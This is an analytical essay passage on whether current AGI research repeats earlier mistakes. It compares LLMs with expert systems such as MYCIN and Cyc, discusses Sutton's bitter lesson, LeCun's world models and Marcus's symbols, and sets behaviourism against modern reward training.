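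Marcus and Brooks remain sceptical. Marcus denies that GPT-6 Astra is AGI and expects AGI to need more than deep learning. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and he has reviewed his predictions every January since. In 2025, he argued that humanoid robots wouldn't become dexterous by watching videos, because videos lack information about touch. Success in mathematics doesn't refute a forecast about robots. Brooks has also suggested, in a remark Mitchell quotes, that steadily faster computers kept AI researchers feeling they were making progress when perhaps they weren't. That suggestion is harder to defend for systems that do useful work their predecessors couldn't.

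The charge of repetition is therefore only partly right. Anyone who extends METR's line to AGI without explaining why AGI lies on that line makes the mistake Bar-Hillel described. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that many readers did this, and METR also warns against it. But the old mistake led to a long series of missed deadlines, while recent forecasts of benchmark scores have often underestimated progress. We don't yet know whether forecasts of AGI will fare as badly as Simon's, because most of their deadlines haven't arrived.

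### Would a new paradigm take long?

Sceptics often add that if LLMs can't become AGI, researchers need a new paradigm and AGI must be far away. Scott Alexander disputes the last step in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $t$ years will probably last about as long again. In one version, the chance that it ends within the next $s$ years is

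$$\frac{s}{t + s}.$$

The transformer, the design behind LLMs, dates from 2017, so $t$ is 9. That gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. An advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Many people who believe in LLMs expect AGI in these same few years.

The result depends on how much of the present approach must be replaced. If AGI needs an advance as basic as the multi-layer network, which Alexander dates to 1967, then $t$ is 59 and the rule gives a 25% chance of such an advance within about 20 years. He thinks AGI is unlikely to need one, because the brain is itself a neural network. The rule estimates when the next big advance will come, but it doesn't imply that this advance will be the one AGI needs.

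Alexander expects a new paradigm to spread quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and they now have the computers for that. Steven Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing from the example of the human brain that a new paradigm could need far less computing power to train than LLMs do.

These arguments show that "LLMs aren't enough" doesn't imply "AGI is decades away". They are less convincing as a reason to expect no delay. Alexander thinks if LLMs stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about, and progress will continue from there. But researchers in the late 1990s already knew about multi-layer neural networks and backpropagation, and most abandoned the approach for over a decade. Such a long wait is less likely now because today's companies have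 far more data and computing power, but a company can test an idea quickly only if someone there thinks it is worth testing.

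## Does AGI research depend on human knowledge as expert systems did?

Some people who think AGI needs a new paradigm criticize LLMs for depending on human knowledge. Specialists supplied the rules for expert systems, and most of what an LLM learns comes from text that people wrote. If this dependence held expert systems back, it may hold LLMs back too.

### How MYCIN chose a drug

MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. As its designer Edward Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System*, the rules attach a certainty factor to their conclusions, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports them. In plain English, three of the rules are:

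- RULE036: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.
- RULE060: if the organism is bacteroides, choose from clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27).
- RULE145: if the patient has meningitis, rule out clindamycin, erythromycin and three other drugs.

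MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it had to identify the organism, so it searched for rules that could do this and found RULE036. Applying that rule required the organism's stain, shape and response to oxygen, which MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* contrasts this backward chaining with forward chaining, which starts from the known data and draws whatever conclusions follow.

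A conclusion was only as certain as its weakest condition allowed. If the doctor was sure of the stain and the shape but gave 0.8 for "anaerobic", RULE036 supported bacteroides with a strength of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. If another rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN combined the two:

$$0.48 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.48) = 0.74.$$

RULE060 then supplied the list of drugs. For a patient with meningitis, RULE145 removed clindamycin and erythromycin, which left chloramphenicol as the highest-rated choice.

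This worked well within its range. In a blind comparison published in 1979, specialists rated MYCIN's treatments for meningitis acceptable 65% of the time, and no member of Stanford's medical faculty in the study scored higher.

### Why expert systems failed

Writing rules for an expert system was slow. A programmer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on past cases and went back to ask what had gone wrong. Specialists often couldn't explain how they reached a decision. Keeping the rules up to date also took a lot of work. By 1987, XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts for each computer order, had about 6,200 rules. Its maintainers expected half of them to change every year, or about 12 per working day.

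Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. In 1975 MYCIN could use only 65 kinds of fact about a case, and Shortliffe called it "dubious" to assume that these included everything clinically relevant. In 1984 John McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera, for whom MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the course ended.

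Part of the problem was that the rules left out the reasons behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that MYCIN's links between symptoms and diagnoses rest on models of disease that the program didn't contain. For example, doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it stains their growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason will still use the drug if a child would otherwise die, but a program that contains only the rule has no basis for making an exception.

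### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought more knowledge would fix the brittleness of expert systems. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that encyclopaedias omit because every reader already has it, such as the fact that people stop buying things when they die. He estimated in 1986 that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He hoped Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn the rest from ordinary text on its own.

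Common sense turned out to be hard to write down. In one well-known story, Cyc's knowledge base stated that people have no electrical parts and that Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc treated the razor as part of "Fred while shaving" and generated a query about whether Fred was still a person. Lenat's team also had to divide the rules into separate contexts, so that "there are no vampires" didn't contradict "Dracula is a vampire".

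Cyc grew to more than 20 million rules and facts and took well over a thousand person-years of labour. Companies and government agencies used it for specialised work, such as finding suitable patients for medical studies, but reading never became its main way of learning. Cyc is the best evidence that expert systems didn't fail just because they had too few rules. A larger collection might still succeed, but Lenat's estimate was so far off that few researchers wanted to try building one.

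### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that expert systems illustrate a much wider pattern. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first and is satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning. He gave four cases:

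- In chess, deep search beat methods based on human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with the addition of programs that learned by playing themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Deep learning later beat both with even less human knowledge.
- In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and then neural networks learned better features from images.

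Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper. Suppose that expert knowledge makes a program as good as a general method with $F$ times the computing power, and that the power available for a given price doubles every $d$ years. The advantage then lasts for

$$T = d \log_2 F$$

years. If $d$ is 1.5, a tenfold advantage lasts about 5 years and a hundredfold advantage about 10. This assumes that the general method keeps improving with more computation, which many methods don't.

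The cases are less clear-cut than Sutton's essay suggests. Deep Blue relied on hand-designed features as well as search. Sutton also accepts that modern vision systems have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same feature detector to every part of an image. People chose that structure because they knew that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in a photograph. The record therefore supports building in less human knowledge, but not eliminating it.

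Many people see LLMs as another confirmation of Sutton's bitter lesson. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, Cook mentions articles that treated GPT-4 and Grok 3 as further support for it. Linguists had spent decades writing grammars for computers, but training models on a simple task with an enormous amount of computation produced far better results. Sutton calls the success of neural networks at language a surprise and a major scientific breakthrough.

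### Sutton's case against LLMs

Sutton nevertheless doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs learn what a person did in a situation, but an intelligent system needs to learn what happens after it acts. He follows McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that predicting the next word is a goal, Sutton replied that it isn't, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world.

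He also argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so an LLM in conversation has nothing to check its knowledge against. An unexpected reply from the user doesn't change the model's weights. He contrasts this with an animal, which acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life.

The contrast between what people say and what happens is less sharp than Sutton suggests. Much text describes consequences, from laboratory reports to complaints about milk left out of the fridge, and a model can't predict such text well without learning something about which events follow which. But the model learns only about consequences that someone wrote down. It can't find out what would have happened if the writer had done something else, whereas a system that acts can try the alternative.

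Patel also objected that people learn a lot by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders and make small improvements. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel was more interested in what lets people make semiconductors, which no squirrel can do. They disagree partly because squirrels are a good place to start if intelligence means adaptation, but culture is too important to treat as a small addition if AGI means doing most human jobs.

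In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton is more precise than before about whether LLMs follow the bitter lesson, calling them both a positive and a negative example. They made it possible to use far more computation, but he expects the limited supply of human text to hold them back eventually. He and his former student Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that keep learning, so they have an interest in this forecast.

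### The era of experience

What Sutton wants instead appears in Silver and Sutton (2025), *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's first champion Go program. He and Sutton propose agents that differ from most LLMs in four ways:

- They learn from one long stream of experience that lasts for months or years, so they can pursue distant goals.
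- They act and observe directly, for example by running programs or controlling laboratory equipment, as well as through conversation.
- Their rewards come from the results of their actions. A person who judges a cake by its recipe may reject a good new idea, while a person who eats the cake reports what actually happened.
- They plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and may develop ways of thinking that don't resemble human language.

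An agent could combine many measurements into one reward. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the formula could later be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning worked mostly in games and simulations with precise rewards, and didn't extend to open-ended problems. They think LLMs achieved breadth but lost the ability to discover new knowledge, and that the new approach can have both.

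Their main evidence is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. The checker responds almost at once, but finding out whether an agent's advice prevents heart attacks may take 20 years, so experience could be much slower to gather outside mathematics and software.

### World models

LeCun, who prefers superhuman adaptable intelligence to AGI as a goal, also thinks that LLMs learn from the wrong data. His concern is that text contains too little information about the physical world. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second, the child has received

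$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

which is about as much data as all the text used to train a large LLM. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. But the comparison counts bytes, not useful information. Children who are born blind receive far less data, and their intelligence develops normally.

LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what difference an action would make. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details like the movement of each leaf. His alternative uses an encoder $E$, a network that summarises a scene, and a predictor $P$. If $x$ is the present scene, $a$ an action and $y$ the scene that follows, training reduces the error

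$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2.$$

The system can therefore ignore the leaves if they don't help predict anything else. Training also has to prevent $E$ from giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero without teaching the system anything.

In 2025, LeCun's group at Meta trained a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot video, it could plan the movements of a robot arm in laboratories that weren't in its training data, though only for simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object. The result supports the method, but it doesn't show that text can't produce a world model.

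Experiments on that question show that predicting sequences can produce a model of the world, but good predictions don't guarantee that the model is right. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Changing this representation changed the moves it predicted. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained another network on the turns taken by New York taxis. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and its accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets.

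### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus thinks AI researchers have learned too little from people, and in 2022 he complained that the field had forgotten the need to do so. He thinks building AGI requires studying how humans reason and how they represent language and complex concepts. He blames the neglect of explicit symbols, especially variables, which can stand for anything.

Marcus showed why variables matter by training a network to copy binary numbers but giving it only even ones, such as 0010 and 0110. When he tested it on an odd number such as 0111, it copied the other digits but gave 0 for the last, because that digit had always been 0 in training. A programmer avoids the mistake by writing "output = $x$", which works for every number. Modern LLMs can copy a number, but Marcus thinks their unreliability with unfamiliar cases has the same cause.

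Rather than a return to expert systems, he wants hybrid systems in which neural networks handle perception and intuition and symbolic programs handle rules and exact reasoning. One of his readers describes how this division works in a car factory. A neural network can recognise from the torque that a wheel nut has gone on crookedly, which is hard to describe in words, while a simple rule can handle a missing nut.

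Sutton thinks the companies rely too much on human knowledge, while Marcus thinks they build in too little structure. Both cite AlphaProof in support, Sutton because it learned from its own attempts and Marcus because it relied on Lean, a symbolic program. Avigad reports that researchers still debate how much AI needs symbolic systems like Lean to become expert in mathematics, but that many think the most promising approaches combine such systems with neural networks.

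### Knowledge that nobody could write down

Defenders of LLMs can reply that expert systems lacked tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, presents this as a proof by contradiction. If a set of human-readable rules could fully describe what an LLM does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than LLMs, so no such rules exist, and rules must be unable to capture the abilities that make LLMs better.

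The proof wrongly generalizes from the expert systems people built to all the ones they could build. The failure of a few thousand rules, or even of Cyc's millions, doesn't show that a trillion would fail. Cheng answers with an ancient Chinese story about Cook Ding, a butcher whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force of the previous cut, all of which affect each other. He thinks no list of separate rules, however long, can describe such a process even in principle. Cheng's claim is also too strong, because physicists routinely use equations to describe quantities that affect each other.

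A more modest version of his argument is convincing. Whether or not the rules could exist, nobody managed to write them, and LLMs learned much of the same knowledge from examples. This removed the cost of interviewing specialists, which was one of the main reasons expert systems failed. It also made LLMs far less brittle, since they can usually say something sensible about cases no programmer anticipated. But this reply doesn't extend to a skill like Cook Ding's, which was in his hands, because he left no text for a model to learn it from.

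### Is human knowledge a good starting point?

Another reply is that reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond what people wrote. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment in which it rewarded a model only for correct answers and gave it no human examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because a system can calculate the consequences of a step without observing the world, so success there doesn't refute his view.

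DeepSeek's model had already learned from a large amount of human text. Patel argued that this kind of training makes LLMs a good basis for learning from experience, because they get some answers right from the start. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it needs about $1/p$ attempts on average to earn its first reward. A pretrained model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts. A model that chose 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about $10^{100}$ to produce a particular answer.

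Sutton agrees that nothing in principle stops researchers from starting with human knowledge, but he thinks that historically those who did so became attached to it and lost to people who didn't. His best example is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started with them. But Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. When a program plays itself, one side wins however badly both play, so it gets useful feedback from the first game. In most real tasks, a beginner gets no reward at all, which makes starting with human knowledge much more valuable.

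### Applying the test

LLMs don't repeat the mistake of expert systems, which was to rely on hand-written rules. Such rules were a reasonable way to configure computers, but the wrong method for anyone who wanted general intelligence. AGI researchers now use models that extract knowledge from text without anyone stating it as rules. So far, adding a new subject to an LLM hasn't required a team of interviewers, and progress hasn't levelled off as it did with expert systems.

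Some of the old dependence on specialists has returned, because developers need experts to create practice problems and ways to check the answers. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed asks who would generate the training data if the engineers at the big AI companies all went on holiday. But a test is usually easier to write than a rule. Someone who can recognise a working program doesn't have to explain how to write it, and a model can practise on the same test thousands of times.

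Sutton's narrower claim, that human knowledge will eventually hold LLMs back, is harder to judge. Progress since 2025 supports his view that experience matters, because much of it came from reinforcement learning and it was fastest where a program can check the result. But the systems that made this progress were built on LLMs, which doesn't support his view that LLMs are the wrong place to start. His claim that LLMs don't adjust when something unexpected happens is also hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, even allowing for the effect of its harness. Under Silver and Sutton's own definition of reinforcement learning, adapting within a prompt is learning from experience, though Sutton can still argue that this isn't enough for a lifetime of learning.

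The evidence for LeCun's view is strongest in robotics, where AI systems are still far less skilled with objects than with text. Marcus can point to the growing use of Lean and of programs that models write and run. In these systems, though, neural networks find the proofs and write the code, and the symbolic part mostly checks or executes the result. Symbols had a much larger role in MYCIN, and these systems don't require anyone to write down what an expert knows.

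The best evidence for Sutton's view would be an agent that learned mainly from its own experience and overtook LLMs across many kinds of task, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo at Go. Nobody has built one yet. Javed expects such systems to do worse than LLMs at first, so poor early scores would be weak evidence against them. Comparing how fast such an agent and an LLM improve at the same unfamiliar task would be more informative.

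## Does training on reward repeat the error of behaviourism?

Sutton wants machines to learn from reward instead of human text, and developers already train LLMs on reward after pretraining. Behaviourist psychologists tried and failed to explain all learning in similar terms, and some critics expect AGI researchers to fail in the same way.

### What behaviourists claimed

Behaviourists explained an animal's behaviour by its surroundings and history, without referring to its thoughts. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, put a rat in a box with a bar that released a food pellet. The rat eventually pressed the bar by chance, got a pellet, and then pressed more often. Skinner called the bar press a response and the pellet a reinforcer. If the bar worked only when a light flashed, the rat learned to press it only then, and Skinner called the light a stimulus. He thought money and praise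 reinforce human behaviour because people have come to associate them with things like food.

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner extended this to language. He claimed that present stimuli and past reinforcement explain what people say, and that the speaker contributes very little. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accepted the laboratory results but argued that Skinner's terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting controlled the response. If she had said "tilted" or mentioned last summer's camping trip, he would have had to name another property. He can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so he can't use it to predict what she will say.

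The term "reinforcement" has the same problem. Skinner defined a reinforcer as whatever strengthens a response, which makes it true by definition that reinforcers strengthen responses. This is harmless in a Skinner box experiment, where the reinforcer is a visible food pellet. But Skinner also said that writers are reinforced by readers centuries in the future, and that thinking reinforces the thinker. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean only that X wants or likes Y.

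He also cited an experiment in which Blodgett let rats explore a maze without any reward. When Blodgett introduced food, these rats made far fewer errors than rats that hadn't explored the maze, so they had apparently learned the layout without being rewarded. In another experiment, monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window. A behaviourist can explain this by a drive to explore, but the explanation is circular again if the only evidence for the drive is that the animal learned. People also understand sentences quite unlike any they have heard, which suggested to Chomsky that children bring complex and perhaps largely innate abilities to learning language.

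*Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later* attributes Chomsky's victory partly to intellectual taste and the legacy of the 1960s, rather than to the arguments alone. That may explain why behaviourism lost so completely, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from Blodgett's rats. The behaviourists' error was to treat reinforcement as nearly the whole explanation of behaviour. Reinforcement is real, and neuroscientists later found dopamine neurons that respond to the difference between expected and actual reward, a quantity that many reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms also use.

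### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist who also worked on AI, turned this history against RL in an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He wrote *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* in about 2016, mainly to criticise warnings about dangerous AI that he thought assumed an RL system. He had no objection to RL in small parts of a mind. His target was the idea that one reward signal could govern the whole of it, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

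1. Basic reinforcement strengthens the link between a situation and an action when a reward follows. The learner doesn't have to understand either of them.
2. Real situations have countless features and allow countless actions. A student facing an equation could apply a theorem, sing on the table or drive home for a sandwich, and she hasn't tried them all to see which one pays.
3. Rewards often arrive years late. Nobody learns to go to college by going many times and noticing that a good job follows.
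4. Something else must therefore pick out the features that matter, propose a few sensible actions and work out which of them led to the reward.
5. That machinery does the intelligent work. A single number that chooses among its proposals explains very little.

According to Loosemore, psychologists went through these steps themselves. They kept adding mechanisms to reinforcement until the mechanisms became their subject of study, which led to cognitive psychology. He also predicted that the computing power RL needs would grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, so that learning to cook a meal would take more computers than a galaxy could hold.

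Kaj Sotala replied in the comments that modern researchers use "reinforcement learning" to name a problem rather than a mechanism. Any method that learns to gain reward counts, including one that plans ahead. Another commenter described the simplest version as predicting how much reward each action will bring and taking the action with the highest prediction, and pointed out that nothing limits how clever the predictor can be. Loosemore answered that this was his point, since the predictor would then be doing the thinking. He was right that the broad definition doesn't explain how any particular system succeeds. But an argument against learning from random actions, like those of a rat pressing bars, doesn't apply to a system that plans.

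RL researchers also have a partial answer to the problem of late rewards. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each state $s$. When it moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it updates the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If passing an exam usually leads to a good job, passing itself gains a high value, and a student can learn from her exam results without waiting for the job. But these value estimates come from repeated experience, and most people go to college once. They rely on reasoning and on what others tell them when they decide to go, as Loosemore would expect.

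One commenter suggested that human intelligence combines large-scale unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in raw data without labels or rewards, with a crude reinforcement learning algorithm that uses those patterns to choose actions. Loosemore replied that the commenter had given no proof. The suggestion now looks prescient, because developers build reasoning models in much this way.

### Is reward enough?

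Two claims about reward, one about goals and one about abilities, are easy to confuse. The reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004, holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it serve to maximise reward, and that a powerful enough RL agent in a rich enough environment could become an AGI. Sutton was one of the paper's four co-authors, who all worked at DeepMind.

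Silver and colleagues argue that simple goals require many abilities in a complicated world. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Even an agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company to collect pebbles. They think these abilities fit together because they all serve one goal. They distinguish their view from behaviourism because an RL agent can build and use internal states. They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle can't learn to run from lions by trial and error.

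Herbert Roitblat calls Silver and colleagues' argument circular in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures whether an agent achieves them, then "maximising reward produces intelligence" is true by definition. He compares it to Molière's doctor, who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The criticism is fair for part of the paper. If an environment gives the most reward only to agents that can use language, then an agent that gets the most reward can use language by definition. But Silver and colleagues also conjecture that real agents will acquire such abilities by trial and error, which could be false. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take.

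Chomsky's complaint about circular definitions applies even less to RL in practice. Skinner decided what the reward had been after seeing the behaviour, whereas an engineer has to write the reward into the program before training starts. If the system then fails to learn, nobody can defend the theory by claiming that the reward was something else.

Roitblat's more important objection is that reward selects among actions but can't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Behaviourists overlooked how much their animals were already inclined to do. Pigeons, for example, peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward, so the key was a lucky choice. Roitblat thinks AlphaZero also started with more than reward, since its designers gave it the rules of the game, a way of representing the board, a method for searching through moves and itself as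 an opponent. The education researcher Stephen Downes replies that neural networks have repeatedly done what critics called conceptually impossible. That is a good reason to distrust such arguments, but it doesn't establish whether those successes came from reward or from the surrounding design. AlphaZero's successor MuZero worked without a built-in model of the rules, though its designers still supplied the possible actions and the search method.

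### Can one number express every goal?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to combining all of an agent's objectives into one number. If a delivery robot earned 1 point for each minute it saved and lost 1,000 for injuring someone, it would maximise its score by accepting one injury to save 1,001 minutes. A larger penalty would only raise the number of minutes needed to outweigh an injury, and an infinite penalty would stop the robot from moving, since every trip carries some risk. Vamplew and colleagues would keep such objectives separate, so that designers don't have to treat safety as something to trade for speed.

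Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. A reward of the standard kind can represent someone's preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One is that she can rank any two outcomes, which rules out values that can't be compared, as some philosophers think happiness and justice can't. Another rules out some common attitudes to risk. Many people would take a certain \$1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. If $u_1$ and $u_5$ are the values they attach to the two prizes, and nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies

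$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5,$$

and the second implies the opposite. No values fit both choices. Some economists would call these people irrational, but a designer may still want a machine that respects what they want.

These are good objections to the reward hypothesis, but they barely weaken the claim that reward is enough for intelligence. That claim requires only that at least one suitable reward would produce the abilities. The pebble collector could become extremely intelligent even if no number can represent justice.

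The other two dogmas concern how researchers study RL. Abel and colleagues think the field has precise models of environments but no standard model of an agent, which they regard as a behaviourist habit. They also think the field treats learning as the search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They would rather treat learning as adaptation that never ends, which is close to Wang's view. They still consider RL a good candidate for a general science of intelligent agents, provided researchers drop these two habits and recognise the limits of reward.

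### What reward adds to a pretrained model

DeepSeek's experiment of January 2025 is the best-known published test of reward on an LLM. The company started with a large pretrained model and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero, earned reward for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. It wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

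$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

In the earlier example of a model that gets 4 of 16 answers right, each correct answer gets about $+1.7$ and each wrong one about $-0.6$. Training then strengthens every word of a correct answer, including the useless ones. This is almost as crude as rewarding a rat, but it works because, over many problems, useful steps appear in correct answers more often than useless ones do.

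As R1-Zero's mathematics score rose, its answers grew longer and it more often went back to check and revise its steps, although the reward training gave it no examples to copy. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the version meant for users, on thousands of readable examples before applying reward, and on more examples afterwards.

Roitblat is right that reward can't strengthen an answer that the model never produces. In the formula, if all 16 answers are wrong, every $A_i$ is effectively zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

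Several studies from 2025 asked whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reward training, allowing them up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models solved more problems. An invented case with two problems shows how both can be true:

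| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes this model far more reliable but narrows what it can do. A study led by Rulin Shao found that rewarding one of the Qwen models at random raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from habits the model already had. The effect largely disappeared in other families of models, which is a reason not to generalise from Qwen.

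Other results suggest that training on reward can teach a model new abilities. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems, and it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that it had failed on every attempt before. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two of them in a row. It went on to combine more than two, which it hadn't practised. Training the model to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect.

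These findings are easier to reconcile if an ability consists of steps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in 10 billion attempts. If rewarding the model on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. Reward only selected steps that already existed, but the ability is new in practice. Evolution produced bats in a similar way, by accumulating small variations through selection. Roitblat is therefore right that selection needs existing behaviour to work on, but wrong if he means that it can't produce new abilities from that behaviour. How often this happens in large commercial models is unclear, because these experiments used fairly small models and companies publish little about their own training.

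### Was Loosemore right?

Loosemore was right that learning from reward depends on other processes. Pretraining meets the requirement of his fourth step by giving the model a sense of what matters in a problem and a short list of sensible things to write next. Nobody has produced a comparable system by applying reward to an untrained network. LLMs acquired language by predicting text, which counts against the stronger hopes of Silver and colleagues, who expected the pursuit of reward to produce the full richness of language.

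His forecast was wrong. Reward training now improves systems that write software and prove theorems, tasks far beyond the insect-level ones he thought were its limit. He also said in the comments that RL stops working when the other machinery becomes clever. DeepSeek's results suggest that RL works better with a more capable model, which produces better answers to reinforce. When the company applied reward directly to a smaller pretrained model, the model reached only 47% on the mathematics competition where R1-Zero reached 71%.

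He could reply that this isn't the kind of RL he attacked, because reward only shaped the LLM's weights during training, and the finished model doesn't calculate a reward before generating text. That is true, and he could use it to defend his claim that a single number can't do a mind's thinking, but not his conclusion that reward becomes pointless once enough machinery surrounds it.

By the test for repeated mistakes, current training on reward fairly clearly avoids behaviourism's error. Behaviourism was wrong to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, but AGI developers don't rely on reinforcement alone, and adding it to pretrained models has so far brought large gains instead of stagnation. The criticism applies more to anyone who expects reward to replace pretraining altogether. It also applies somewhat to the habit of treating learning as a task to finish. Blodgett's rats were learning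 their way around the maze before anyone had set them a task, but developers still usually stop training a model's weights when they release it.
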